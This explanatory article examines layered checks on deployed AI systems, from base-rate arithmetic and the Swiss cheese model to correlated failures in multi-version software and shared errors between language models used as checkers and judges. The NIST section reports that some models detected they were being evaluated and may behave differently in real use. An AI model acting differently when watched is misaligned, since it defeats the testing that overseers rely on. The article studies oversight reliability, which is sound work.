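# Layered controls and independent evidence as protection against errors in deployed AI systems

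## What are layered controls, and which errors are they meant to catch?

An AI system is deployed once an organisation relies on it for real work, such as scoring loan applications, reading medical scans or sorting benefit claims. Layered controls are several checks that the organisation adds around one such system, so that if one check misses an error, another may catch it. Each check, or layer, may prevent an error, detect it before anyone acts on it, or correct it afterwards. The usual layers are second sources of data, tests on unusual cases, human review, comparison of predictions with later outcomes, appeals by the people affected, and challenge from outsiders. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants used layers long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

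### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most of its flags

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to screen 100,000 claims, and 2,000 of them are improper, meaning the claimant has no right to the money. Suppose also that the system flags 80% of the improper claims and 5% of the proper ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
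| Proper claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are false flags, cases the system marks as problems when they are not. The 400 are misses, real problems it fails to mark. The system gets the other 94,700 of the 100,000 cases right, so an agency could truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate, even though 4,900 of its 6,500 flags (75%) are wrong.

The cause is the rarity of improper claims. For each improper claim there are 49 proper ones, so even a small error rate on the proper claims produces more flags than a high success rate on the improper ones. In general, the share of flags that are right is

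(catch rate × share improper) ÷ (catch rate × share improper + false-flag rate × share proper)

which here comes to 0.016 ÷ 0.065, or about 25%. If half of all claims were improper, the same system with the same two rates would be right in 94% of its flags. With improper claims at 2%, the agency would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 1.6% merely to have half of its flags right. Overall accuracy hides all of this. A system that never flagged anything would score 98%.

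The flags are still useful, because a flagged claim is about twelve times as likely to be improper as a claim drawn at random. That justifies having someone review the claim, but not stopping the payment. The table also shows that a layer can reduce one kind of error without affecting the other. A caseworker who rereads every flagged claim may clear many of the 4,900 proper claims flagged by mistake, but will never find any of the 400 improper claims that were missed, because only flagged claims reach the caseworker.

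### Why tests before release are not enough

Testing the system beforehand, and releasing it only when it performs well enough, would still leave the agency with undiscovered errors. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives three reasons. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. The report is mainly about generative AI, which produces text or images. A claims screener that computes a score from a form would normally return the same score each time, so the agency's larger worry is the gap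 between the test setting and real use.

The time required also limits what testing can show. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one is only about even. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

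Aircraft makers avoid this problem by also examining the design until they have strong grounds to believe that it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of that, *n* hours of testing without a failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach cannot be used for most AI components, because these components learn their behaviour from examples and nobody understands their inner workings in enough detail.

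A benefits agency can aim for an error rate nearer one in a thousand than one in a billion. Tests alone might be enough to show that it has met that target, but only if the testers draw their cases at random from the real mix of use, know the right answer to each, and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. The agency would struggle to meet each of these conditions. Its old files record what caseworkers decided, which was not always correct, and the rules may change by next year. Some events will also be missing from any test sample. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

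### Four sources of error, and a fifth that is different

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and their regulators have had to consider how such models fail. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, is advisory, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents that act on their own, but a claims screener is close to the traditional models it was written for. Four sources of error follow from its account of model risk.

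- **Wrong input data.** An employer reports a yearly bonus as a monthly wage. The system calculates correctly from a false number and flags the claim.
- **A wrong model.** The developers assumed that honest claimants have steady incomes. Seasonal workers do not, so the system flags them although every figure on their forms is true.
- **A right model for the wrong purpose.** The developers built the system to pick out claims for a closer look, and a manager uses it to stop payments. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs carries high risk when people misapply it.
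- **A world that has changed.** A large factory closes, thousands of people with unfamiliar work histories apply at once, and patterns that used to indicate an improper claim now indicate a lost job.

These errors all look the same to the claimant, who in each case receives a letter about a flagged claim, but they need different repairs. Retraining the model would not correct the employer's mistake, and better wage data would not help the seasonal worker. A second data source can expose a wrong wage, but it is little help when a manager misuses a correct score. In that case the data and the score are both fine, so someone has to question how the score is being used.

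The third source is unforeseen interaction between parts that each work as specified, which makes it easy to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often happen this way. They blame engineers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate users, and leave out the organisation. For the agency, the system includes the score, the letter, the caseworker and the rule for when payments stop.

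The errors at issue here are the system's own, not those caused by deliberate attack. An attacker might feed trial claims to the screener to learn which answers avoid a flag, or tamper with its training data. A claimant who lies on the form is not attacking the system in this sense, because the screener is meant to catch such claims. Rao and colleagues make the same division when they list monitoring of whether a system works as intended separately from monitoring for attacks and misuse. The difference matters for layers because an attacker looks for gaps and returns to any that work, so a check with a good record against honest mistakes may have a poor one against attackers.

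### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a design mistake. It can put the system into an incorrect internal state, which these engineers call an error. If nothing corrects that state in time, the system fails, meaning it departs from the behaviour people expect of it. (In everyday usage, and for the benefits agency, an error is a wrong output.) The distinction is useful because it shows an interval between the defect and the harm in which a further check can intervene.

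Defence in depth means filling that interval with several barriers. Bloomfield and Rushby's model case is the nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant. If the plant drifts towards unsafe conditions, a limitation system intervenes and keeps it running within safe bounds. If that fails too, a shutdown system stops the plant. Engineers can vouch strongly only for the shutdown system, but the limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby want the same arrangement around AI, with simpler and better understood components protecting against failures in a component that nobody can fully vouch for. They also warn that every barrier brings its own hazards. A fire-suppression system can itself fail, and a guard that is too sensitive will keep interrupting a system that is working properly. In the agency, a second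 database with stale records could hold up claims that the screener had rightly passed.

Most people now picture defence in depth using the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. It came out of accident research in the 1980s, when inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found causes well beyond the operator who had made the last mistake. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes for the defences and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested the Swiss cheese image. In the version that became famous, which Reason wrote for doctors in *Human error* (2000), each defence is a slice with holes that keep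 opening, closing and moving, and harm follows when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Some holes come from people at the point of action. Others come from decisions made long before by designers and managers, and these can lie dormant for years. For example, a manager creates a hole of the second kind by allowing reviewers two minutes per claim.

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), acknowledges that a single emergency can defeat every check against operating on the wrong part of the body at once. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a testable scientific theory. The model is useful for thinking about where defences might be missing,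 but it gives no estimate of how much any one defence helps.

### Before release, at the decision, and afterwards

The layers act at different times, and the timing determines whom they protect. Before release, developers can test the system on rare, extreme or deliberately difficult inputs instead of a typical sample. They can also use shadow running, in which the system processes live claims and the agency records its outputs without acting on them. Errors found at this stage harm nobody. The Federal Reserve generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but in urgent cases it allows them to use the model before validation, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

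When deciding a claim, the agency can compare it with an independent source of data, such as tax records, or have a caseworker review it. If these layers work, they protect the particular claimant, but they add time to every claim that goes through them.

Outcomes analysis and appeals take place after the decision, when a claimant may already have gone months without money. An appeal can restore the money but can't undo the delay. Outcomes analysis compares the system's outputs with what turned out to be true. It usually doesn't help that claimant, but it helps later ones a good deal because its findings can inform the design and the next round of tests. The Federal Reserve wants models to be challenged from development through monitoring by critics with the expertise, independence and standing to get them changed.

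Safety professionals tend to forget the late layers. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people in health-care quality who said they knew Reason's model well. Only 14 of them recognised that a procedure that reduces the consequences of an error also counts as a slice. When asked how to make care safer, 76 chose to plug a hole and 27 chose to add a slice. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession, though volunteers probably know the model better than their colleagues do.

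### What would show that a check works

Suppose the agency gives every flagged claim to a second reader and wants to know whether this reduces errors. It needs a way to establish which claims were improper without relying on the opinions of the system or the reader, such as a thorough investigation of a random sample. The strength of the evidence then depends on what the agency compares.

A randomised trial is the strongest design. The agency randomly assigns some flagged claims to a second reader, and investigators who don't know which claims were assigned then establish the facts of every claim in both groups. Since only chance separated the groups, any difference too large to be luck comes from the second reader. However, a trial measures the effect only under the conditions tested. Student volunteers reviewing invented claims with plenty of time may behave quite differently from caseworkers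 with a backlog.

In a natural experiment, circumstances divide cases into groups in a way that resembles random assignment. For example, if a rule sends every claim above a certain sum to a second reader, researchers can compare claims just above that sum with claims just below it. They then have to argue that the two groups are otherwise alike, and others can dispute this.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker. If false flags fall from 4,900 to 3,000 in the year after the second readers start, the second readers may have caused the drop, or the agency may have bought better wage data that year. Organisations also often add a check after an unusually bad year, and the following year tends to be closer to normal even if nothing changes.

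A case study follows one system or one failure in detail. Unlike averages, it can show that an error got past a particular check, and often how, but not how frequently this happens. Case studies also lean towards disasters because, as Reason observed of unusually safe organisations, successful outcomes rarely attract attention. For example, there is seldom an inquiry when a second reader stops an improper payment.

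## How much do extra layers help when they can fail together?

Suppose 1,000 of a benefits agency's decisions are wrong, and a check catches 900 of them. The agency adds a second check, which also catches nine wrong decisions in ten. If it does as well on the 100 that got past the first check as on the others, it will catch 90 of them and leave 10. Under the product rule, when checks fail independently, the share of errors that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates, here 10% × 10% = 1%. A third independent check of the same quality would reduce that share to one in a thousand, and six in total would reduce it to one in a million.

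This rule implies that an organisation could reach any standard with enough mediocre checks. The reliability researcher Bev Littlewood dismisses such results as "little more than mathematical curiosities" in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), because real components rarely, if ever, fail independently. The 100 decisions that the first check missed are not a random sample of the agency's errors, and whatever made the first check miss them may make the second miss them too.

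The dependence factor measures how far two checks depart from the product rule:

D = P(both miss) ÷ (P(A misses) × P(B misses))

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) uses this ratio, D, for computer programs that fail on the same input. D is 1 when the checks fail independently, above 1 when they miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, and below 1 when each tends to catch what the other misses. If each check misses 10% of errors, D cannot exceed 10, because the two cannot jointly miss more than either misses alone. When D is 10, the second check adds nothing. If each check misses only one error in a thousand, D can be as high as 1,000, and at a D of 10 the second check would still catch 99% of what the first missed.

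### Why checks built separately still miss the same cases

Having different people build checks separately is not enough to make the checks independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program for the same task and the system adopts the answer most of the programs give. Their argument carries over to checks on an AI system's decisions.

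Imagine all the checks that competent people might have built for a given job. The difficulty of a case *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of those checks that would miss it. Building two checks separately is like drawing two at random from this pool. On any one case the draws are independent, so both checks miss it with probability θ(*x*)². The joint miss rate over all cases is the average of that quantity, and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

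P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The second term can only increase the probability of joint failure, because a variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Dividing both sides by the first term gives D = 1 + variance ÷ (average)².

The penalty depends on how much harder some errors are to catch than others. In each row below, a single check misses 10% of errors on average.

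| How hard the cases are | One check misses | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half the cases: 1%; the other half: 19% | 10% | 1.81% | 0.34% |
| Nine tenths of cases: 1%; one tenth: 91% | 10% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

In the second row, the joint miss rate is ½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 0.0181, so D is 1.81 and the second check is still well worth having. In the third row, it is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.0829, so D is about 8.3. Nearly all of the first check's misses come from the hard tenth of cases, where the second check also misses 91% of errors. Ten such checks would still let through 3.9% of errors, while the product rule gives one in ten billion.

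An agency that knew only the 10% figure could not tell which row it was in. A low miss rate doesn't imply independence either, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between cases. They illustrated this with a hypothetical spread of difficulty that they considered plausible. On average, a program failed on two in 10,000 inputs, and even the hardest inputs caused only a tenth of programs to fail. Five programs voting together failed about a hundred times less often than one, but would have failed more than a hundred thousand times less often if their failures had been independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, instead of the five that would have been enough with independent failures.

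Majority voting can also increase errors. On a case that 60% of programs would get wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and with enough voters the wrong answer becomes nearly certain. If a system faces enough cases like this, the group does worse overall than a single program. This cannot happen when one objection is enough to stop a decision, because an extra check cannot overrule a correct objection.

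Physical equipment has the same problem. Littlewood gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could do the job alone. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers often summarise such common-cause failures by estimating the probability that, when one component fails, a shared cause has also disabled the others. Littlewood cites an earlier study that had some data for values of this probability between 0.07 and 0.4. The study considered a three-component system that works as long as two components do and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. Each component could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with a realistic allowance for common causes.

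### Checks that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both checks come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to checks built by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Covariance then takes the place of variance:

P(both miss) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

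The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A caseworker may struggle with a claim that lists thirty short jobs, while a computer match against tax records handles the jobs correctly but fails when a surname has changed.

In the third row of the table, the joint miss rate would be much lower if the hard tenth for check A and the hard tenth for check B contained different cases. Each check would still miss 10% of errors, but on the cases that are hard for one, the other would miss only 1%. The joint miss rate would fall from 8.3% to 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected from independent checks.

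Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one experimental example they mention used deliberately planted errors, and they call it contrived. But even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair can be expected to miss fewer errors than pairs built by a single method, provided the two methods are equally good on average and do not find exactly the same cases hard.

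A second check's own miss rate matters as well as how much it differs from the first. Suppose the agency can add either a second check of the same kind or an unrelated check that misses 30% of errors, whether they are hard or easy. The unrelated check brings the joint miss rate to 10% × 30% = 3%. That is worse than the 1.81% from a second check of the same kind in the second row of the table, but much better than the 8.3% in the third row.

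To choose well, the agency needs to know how often its checks fail together, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that this must be measured in each system. The agency could run both checks on 1,000 decisions it knows are wrong, keeping each check's results hidden from the other, and count the errors that both miss. It should expect about 10 if the checks fail independently, about 18 under the second row's assumptions and about 83 under the third's. A count of 10 typically varies by about 3 in either direction by chance, so this test would easily identify the worst case but might not distinguish between the other two.

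Showing that a pair of layers has a very low failure rate takes more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. A rate of one in ten thousand requires about 46,000 failure-free trials, which engineers completed for the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

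### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nancy Leveson, who objected to the Swiss cheese model because it assumes independent barriers, had already tested that assumption in software with John Knight. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes their experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program received a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

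Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier project. Six of the student programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

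The ratio of 1,255 to 126 is about ten, but it counts a case only once even if eight programs failed on it. The dependence factor, D, is defined for pairs of programs. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply about 4,550 joint failures of pairs, compared with about 128 if failures were independent, so the average pair had a D of roughly 36.

Some of the faults behind these numbers were plain misunderstandings. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and one way is to look at the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with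 the limited precision of the calculation.

Shared mistakes were only part of the explanation. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found that different logical errors could also produce failures on the same inputs. Some inputs were difficult for several parts of the calculation at once. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed something similar when they treated difficulty as a property of the case itself. Inspecting two checks and finding no shared mistake therefore does not establish that they will fail separately.

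The extra programs still helped. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible trio would have performed under majority voting. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million and a trio about 40 times, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, trios with the same individual failure rates would have failed about once in a million, so someone relying on the product rule would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

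### The dispute over student programmers

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They said that the programs were classroom work, written without a proper development process and inadequately tested, and that the task was small. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment.

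Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that UCLA's programs had failed more often in the cases where it published failure rates. They found no evidence that UCLA had tested for independence. Its researchers had counted identical faults in the code, but programs can fail together without sharing a fault. One participant in Knight and Leveson's experiment with more than ten years of professional programming experience had produced faults that coincided with those of a student at the other university who had no such experience.

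Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals would probably have produced somewhat different results, but they doubted that there would have been fewer joint failures and suggested that students' mistakes might be more random than professionals'. Neither side had an experiment to settle this. Later evidence weakened the critics' case on the main question, whether the programs failed independently. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran a similar analysis on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and again found that the failures were not independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in 48 programs written by AI coding agents.

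Bishop gives a better reason for caution about the size of the effect. The missile task combines many conditions with "or". Suppose the agency's screener flags a claim if any one of fifteen rules applies. A mistake in one rule then changes the output only on claims where no other rule triggers a flag, and those are the same claims for every version of the screener. Two versions with unrelated mistakes will therefore tend to fail together. If the correct output is "no flag" on one claim in twenty, this effect alone gives a D of about 20. Bishop thinks the missile task may be close to a worst case in this respect. Later experiments on tasks without this structure also found dependent failures, so the rejection of independence stands, but the factors of 10 and 36 can't be assumed to apply to other systems.

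### Shared specifications and the gains from extra versions

Bishop reviewed nine experiments in which separate teams wrote programs from the same specification, and found that the specification was the most common source of shared faults. Where it was ambiguous or incomplete, teams often filled the gap in the same wrong way. Knight and Leveson's specification, which had been used in an earlier project, seems to have had unusually few of these flaws.

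Ordinary testing removed few of these faults. In one experiment with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, acceptance testing removed only 2 of the 12 faults that came from the specification, but 84 of the 92 others. Testing each layer on its own can therefore raise the dependence factor even as it lowers every miss rate, because it removes faults unique to one layer faster than faults the layers share.

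An agency's manual is the equivalent of a specification. If the manual defines income in a way that makes seasonal workers look dishonest, the screener, the caseworker who reviews its flags and the auditor who samples the caseworker's decisions will all apply the same definition, so all three may agree on a wrong decision.

The gains that Bishop reports vary widely. In one NASA experiment, the average trio of programs had a failure rate lower than a single program's by a factor of only 4. This number is uncertain, because the failure rates that Knight and Leveson quote for what appears to be the same experiment imply a factor of 30. In a later flight-control experiment, the average gain was a factor of about 13, or 58 when Bishop included the voting system's ability to correct errors. He attributes the larger gain to better programs that had fewer faults in common.

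The benefit also varies widely between trios, so an organisation that builds only one may do much better or worse than the average. In the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but one in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

### The case against many weak layers

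Every layer takes money and attention that could have gone elsewhere. In a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that people praise layered defences without considering this trade-off. If a building's alarms, cameras and locks all run on one power supply, a single outage disables them, and the money might have been better spent on one strong lock. More layers also make a system harder to understand as a whole, so mistakes in the overall design are easier to overlook. One commenter suggested that even several weak layers may not stop a strong threat.

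Adding a layer can weaken another defence. Airbus used software written by separate teams in its A320 flight controls. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between the software engineers and the system engineers. Boeing relied on those conversations to catch mistakes in the requirements, the kind of mistake that separate teams are likely to share.

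Adding a second screener can also increase false flags. If two screeners each wrongly flag 5% of 98,000 proper claims, and a flag from either is enough to hold up a payment, up to 9,800 honest claimants will wait for their money, compared with 4,900 with one screener. If the screeners' errors are independent, which helps reduce misses, about 9,550 will wait, close to the maximum.

False confidence may do more damage than any of these. Knight and Leveson describe how advocates of N-version programming assumed that the programs would fail independently, and argued that each one therefore needed less testing because the vote would make up for it. One suggestion was that an organisation could buy its programs by mail order from hobbyists. A manager who believes that two checks miss 1% of errors, when they miss 8.3%, may likewise decide that appeals or audits are no longer worth paying for.

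Safety engineers reply that layers were never meant to excuse weak barriers. Another commenter on OscarD's post argued that even a very good barrier needs another behind it, because no barrier works every time. Adding a check cannot increase the number of missed errors, as long as any one check can stop an error on its own and the new check does not make people careless about the old ones. Even in the worst row of the table, a second check reduces the wrong decisions that get through from 100 to 83 in every thousand. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. In one such system, built by professional programmers to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the failures.

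OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so agencies must still choose between one better layer and two ordinary ones. The dependence factor, D, helps settle that choice. An agency whose check misses 10% of errors might spend its money on halving that rate to 5%, or on adding a second check that also misses 10%. Adding the second check is better if D is below 5, which makes it clearly the better option in the table's second row but the worse one in the third.

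However, halving a miss rate gets harder each time, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In a large set of problem reports from IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Few organisations have compared the two ways of spending the same money. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing.

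Bishop would often put the extra effort into a protective system that works on a different principle, rather than into a third program. If the specification is faulty, a third program written from it gives, in his words, "high conformity to the wrong specification", whereas the different system may catch the fault. Nuclear plants, for example, back up control rods with a separate supply of water containing boron. Bishop also thinks that separately written programs justify the most confidence when each is already unlikely to contain a fault, because then two of the three will probably be sound and can outvote the other.

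## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using a second AI model to check every output of an AI system is usually cheaper than using a person. The second model can act as a checker, redoing the task so that a person reviews only the cases where the two models disagree. It can act as a judge, marking the first model's answer right or wrong. Or it can be one of several voters, with the system adopting the most common answer.

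Suppose the benefits agency uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort 1,000 claims into four categories, and the model gets 100 wrong. A second model, which also gets 100 wrong, sorts them again, and people review every claim on which the two disagree. An error then goes undetected only if both models choose the same wrong category. If the models made errors independently and picked wrong categories at random, both would be wrong on about 10 claims and would agree on about 3 of those. But if the dependence factor is 5, both are wrong on 50 claims, and if they choose the same wrong category on 60% of those, 30 errors go undetected. The check still catches the other 70, but people also have to review 50 claims that the first model had sorted correctly.

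It matters both how often two models fail on the same case and how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Researchers have mostly measured one of these or a mixture of the two.

### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often, of the questions both got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer.

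When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The HELM figures are higher partly because its questions have four options, while most Hugging Face questions have ten. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, but buying from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

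Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers who don't know the capital of Australia will probably both say Sydney. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They gave questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question clustered on the same option, then measured how much the pair's agreement on wrong answers exceeded what this clustering would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how differently the two models wrote.

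Tempting wrong answers therefore explain some of the matching, but not all of it. The remaining excess is hard to interpret because the calculation assumes that two models get a question wrong independently, so questions that are hard for every model add to the excess. An operator doesn't need to resolve this, because a tempting wrong answer gets past the checker whether or not the two models have anything else in common.

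Shared errors can also affect the same person at several organisations. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a job market in which 20 employers were hiring for the same job. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of these rejections were errors. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may also be rejected by the next employer's model.

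### Are better models more alike?

On both leaderboards, more accurate models had more similar errors, and the similarity was greatest when both models in a pair were accurate. This remained true after Kim and colleagues allowed for models that came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure they call CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

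CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose each model gets 90% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 0.3% (10% × 10% × ⅓), so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 87% of questions, CAPA is (87 − 81.3) ÷ (100 − 81.3), or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

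Goel and colleagues also count how strongly a model favours each option, not just its first choice. For each question, they multiply the probabilities the two models give each option, then add up the results. Two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions then score almost the same as two that split 51 to 49 in the same direction. Tieman and Markou object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, whereas an operator who adds a second model cares about what happens when the first fails.

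Both 2025 papers mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, such as Meta's Llama 3 models. Later results are mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none of the largest systems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The weaker models shared simple mistakes that the strongest ones avoided. On one problem, for example, 254 programs used a method that was too slow, and four models wrote 209 of them.

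The findings may be compatible. Kim and colleagues asked whether two wrong answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed the same tests. Stronger models could fail together less often but be more likely to give the same wrong answer when they do. The tasks also differ, since there are far fewer ways to get a multiple-choice question wrong than to get a program wrong.

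### When one model marks another's work

A model judging other models' answers usually has no answer key, so its marks depend on the answers it would give itself. Kim and colleagues tested this on HELM by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key. Such a judge passes any wrong answer that matches its own and fails right answers to the questions it gets wrong.

Suppose the judge gets 80% of questions right and the model under test gets 60% right. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and on 60% of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge then marks wrong answers as right on 9% of all questions and right answers as wrong on 5%, so it puts the model's accuracy at 64%, four points too high. In Kim and colleagues' data, every judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate stronger ones. An agency that used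 last year's model to grade this year's better one would probably underestimate the improvement.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers. Nine judges used their own knowledge to mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. One judge, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. In a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

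Across all the models, judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues held the accuracy of the marked model constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's marks with known right answers, separately for each combination of judge and model. The agency would need people to establish the right answers for a sample of claims, but it could then correct the judge's figures for the rest.

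### Programs written by AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, researchers repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and then ran on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

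The ratio of 429 to 115 understates the dependence because one program failed on 10,469 cases, more than the other 47 programs combined. When a program fails that often, some of its failures will coincide with those of other programs by chance, which raises the expected number of joint failures. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, there were 419 joint failures, when about 3 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

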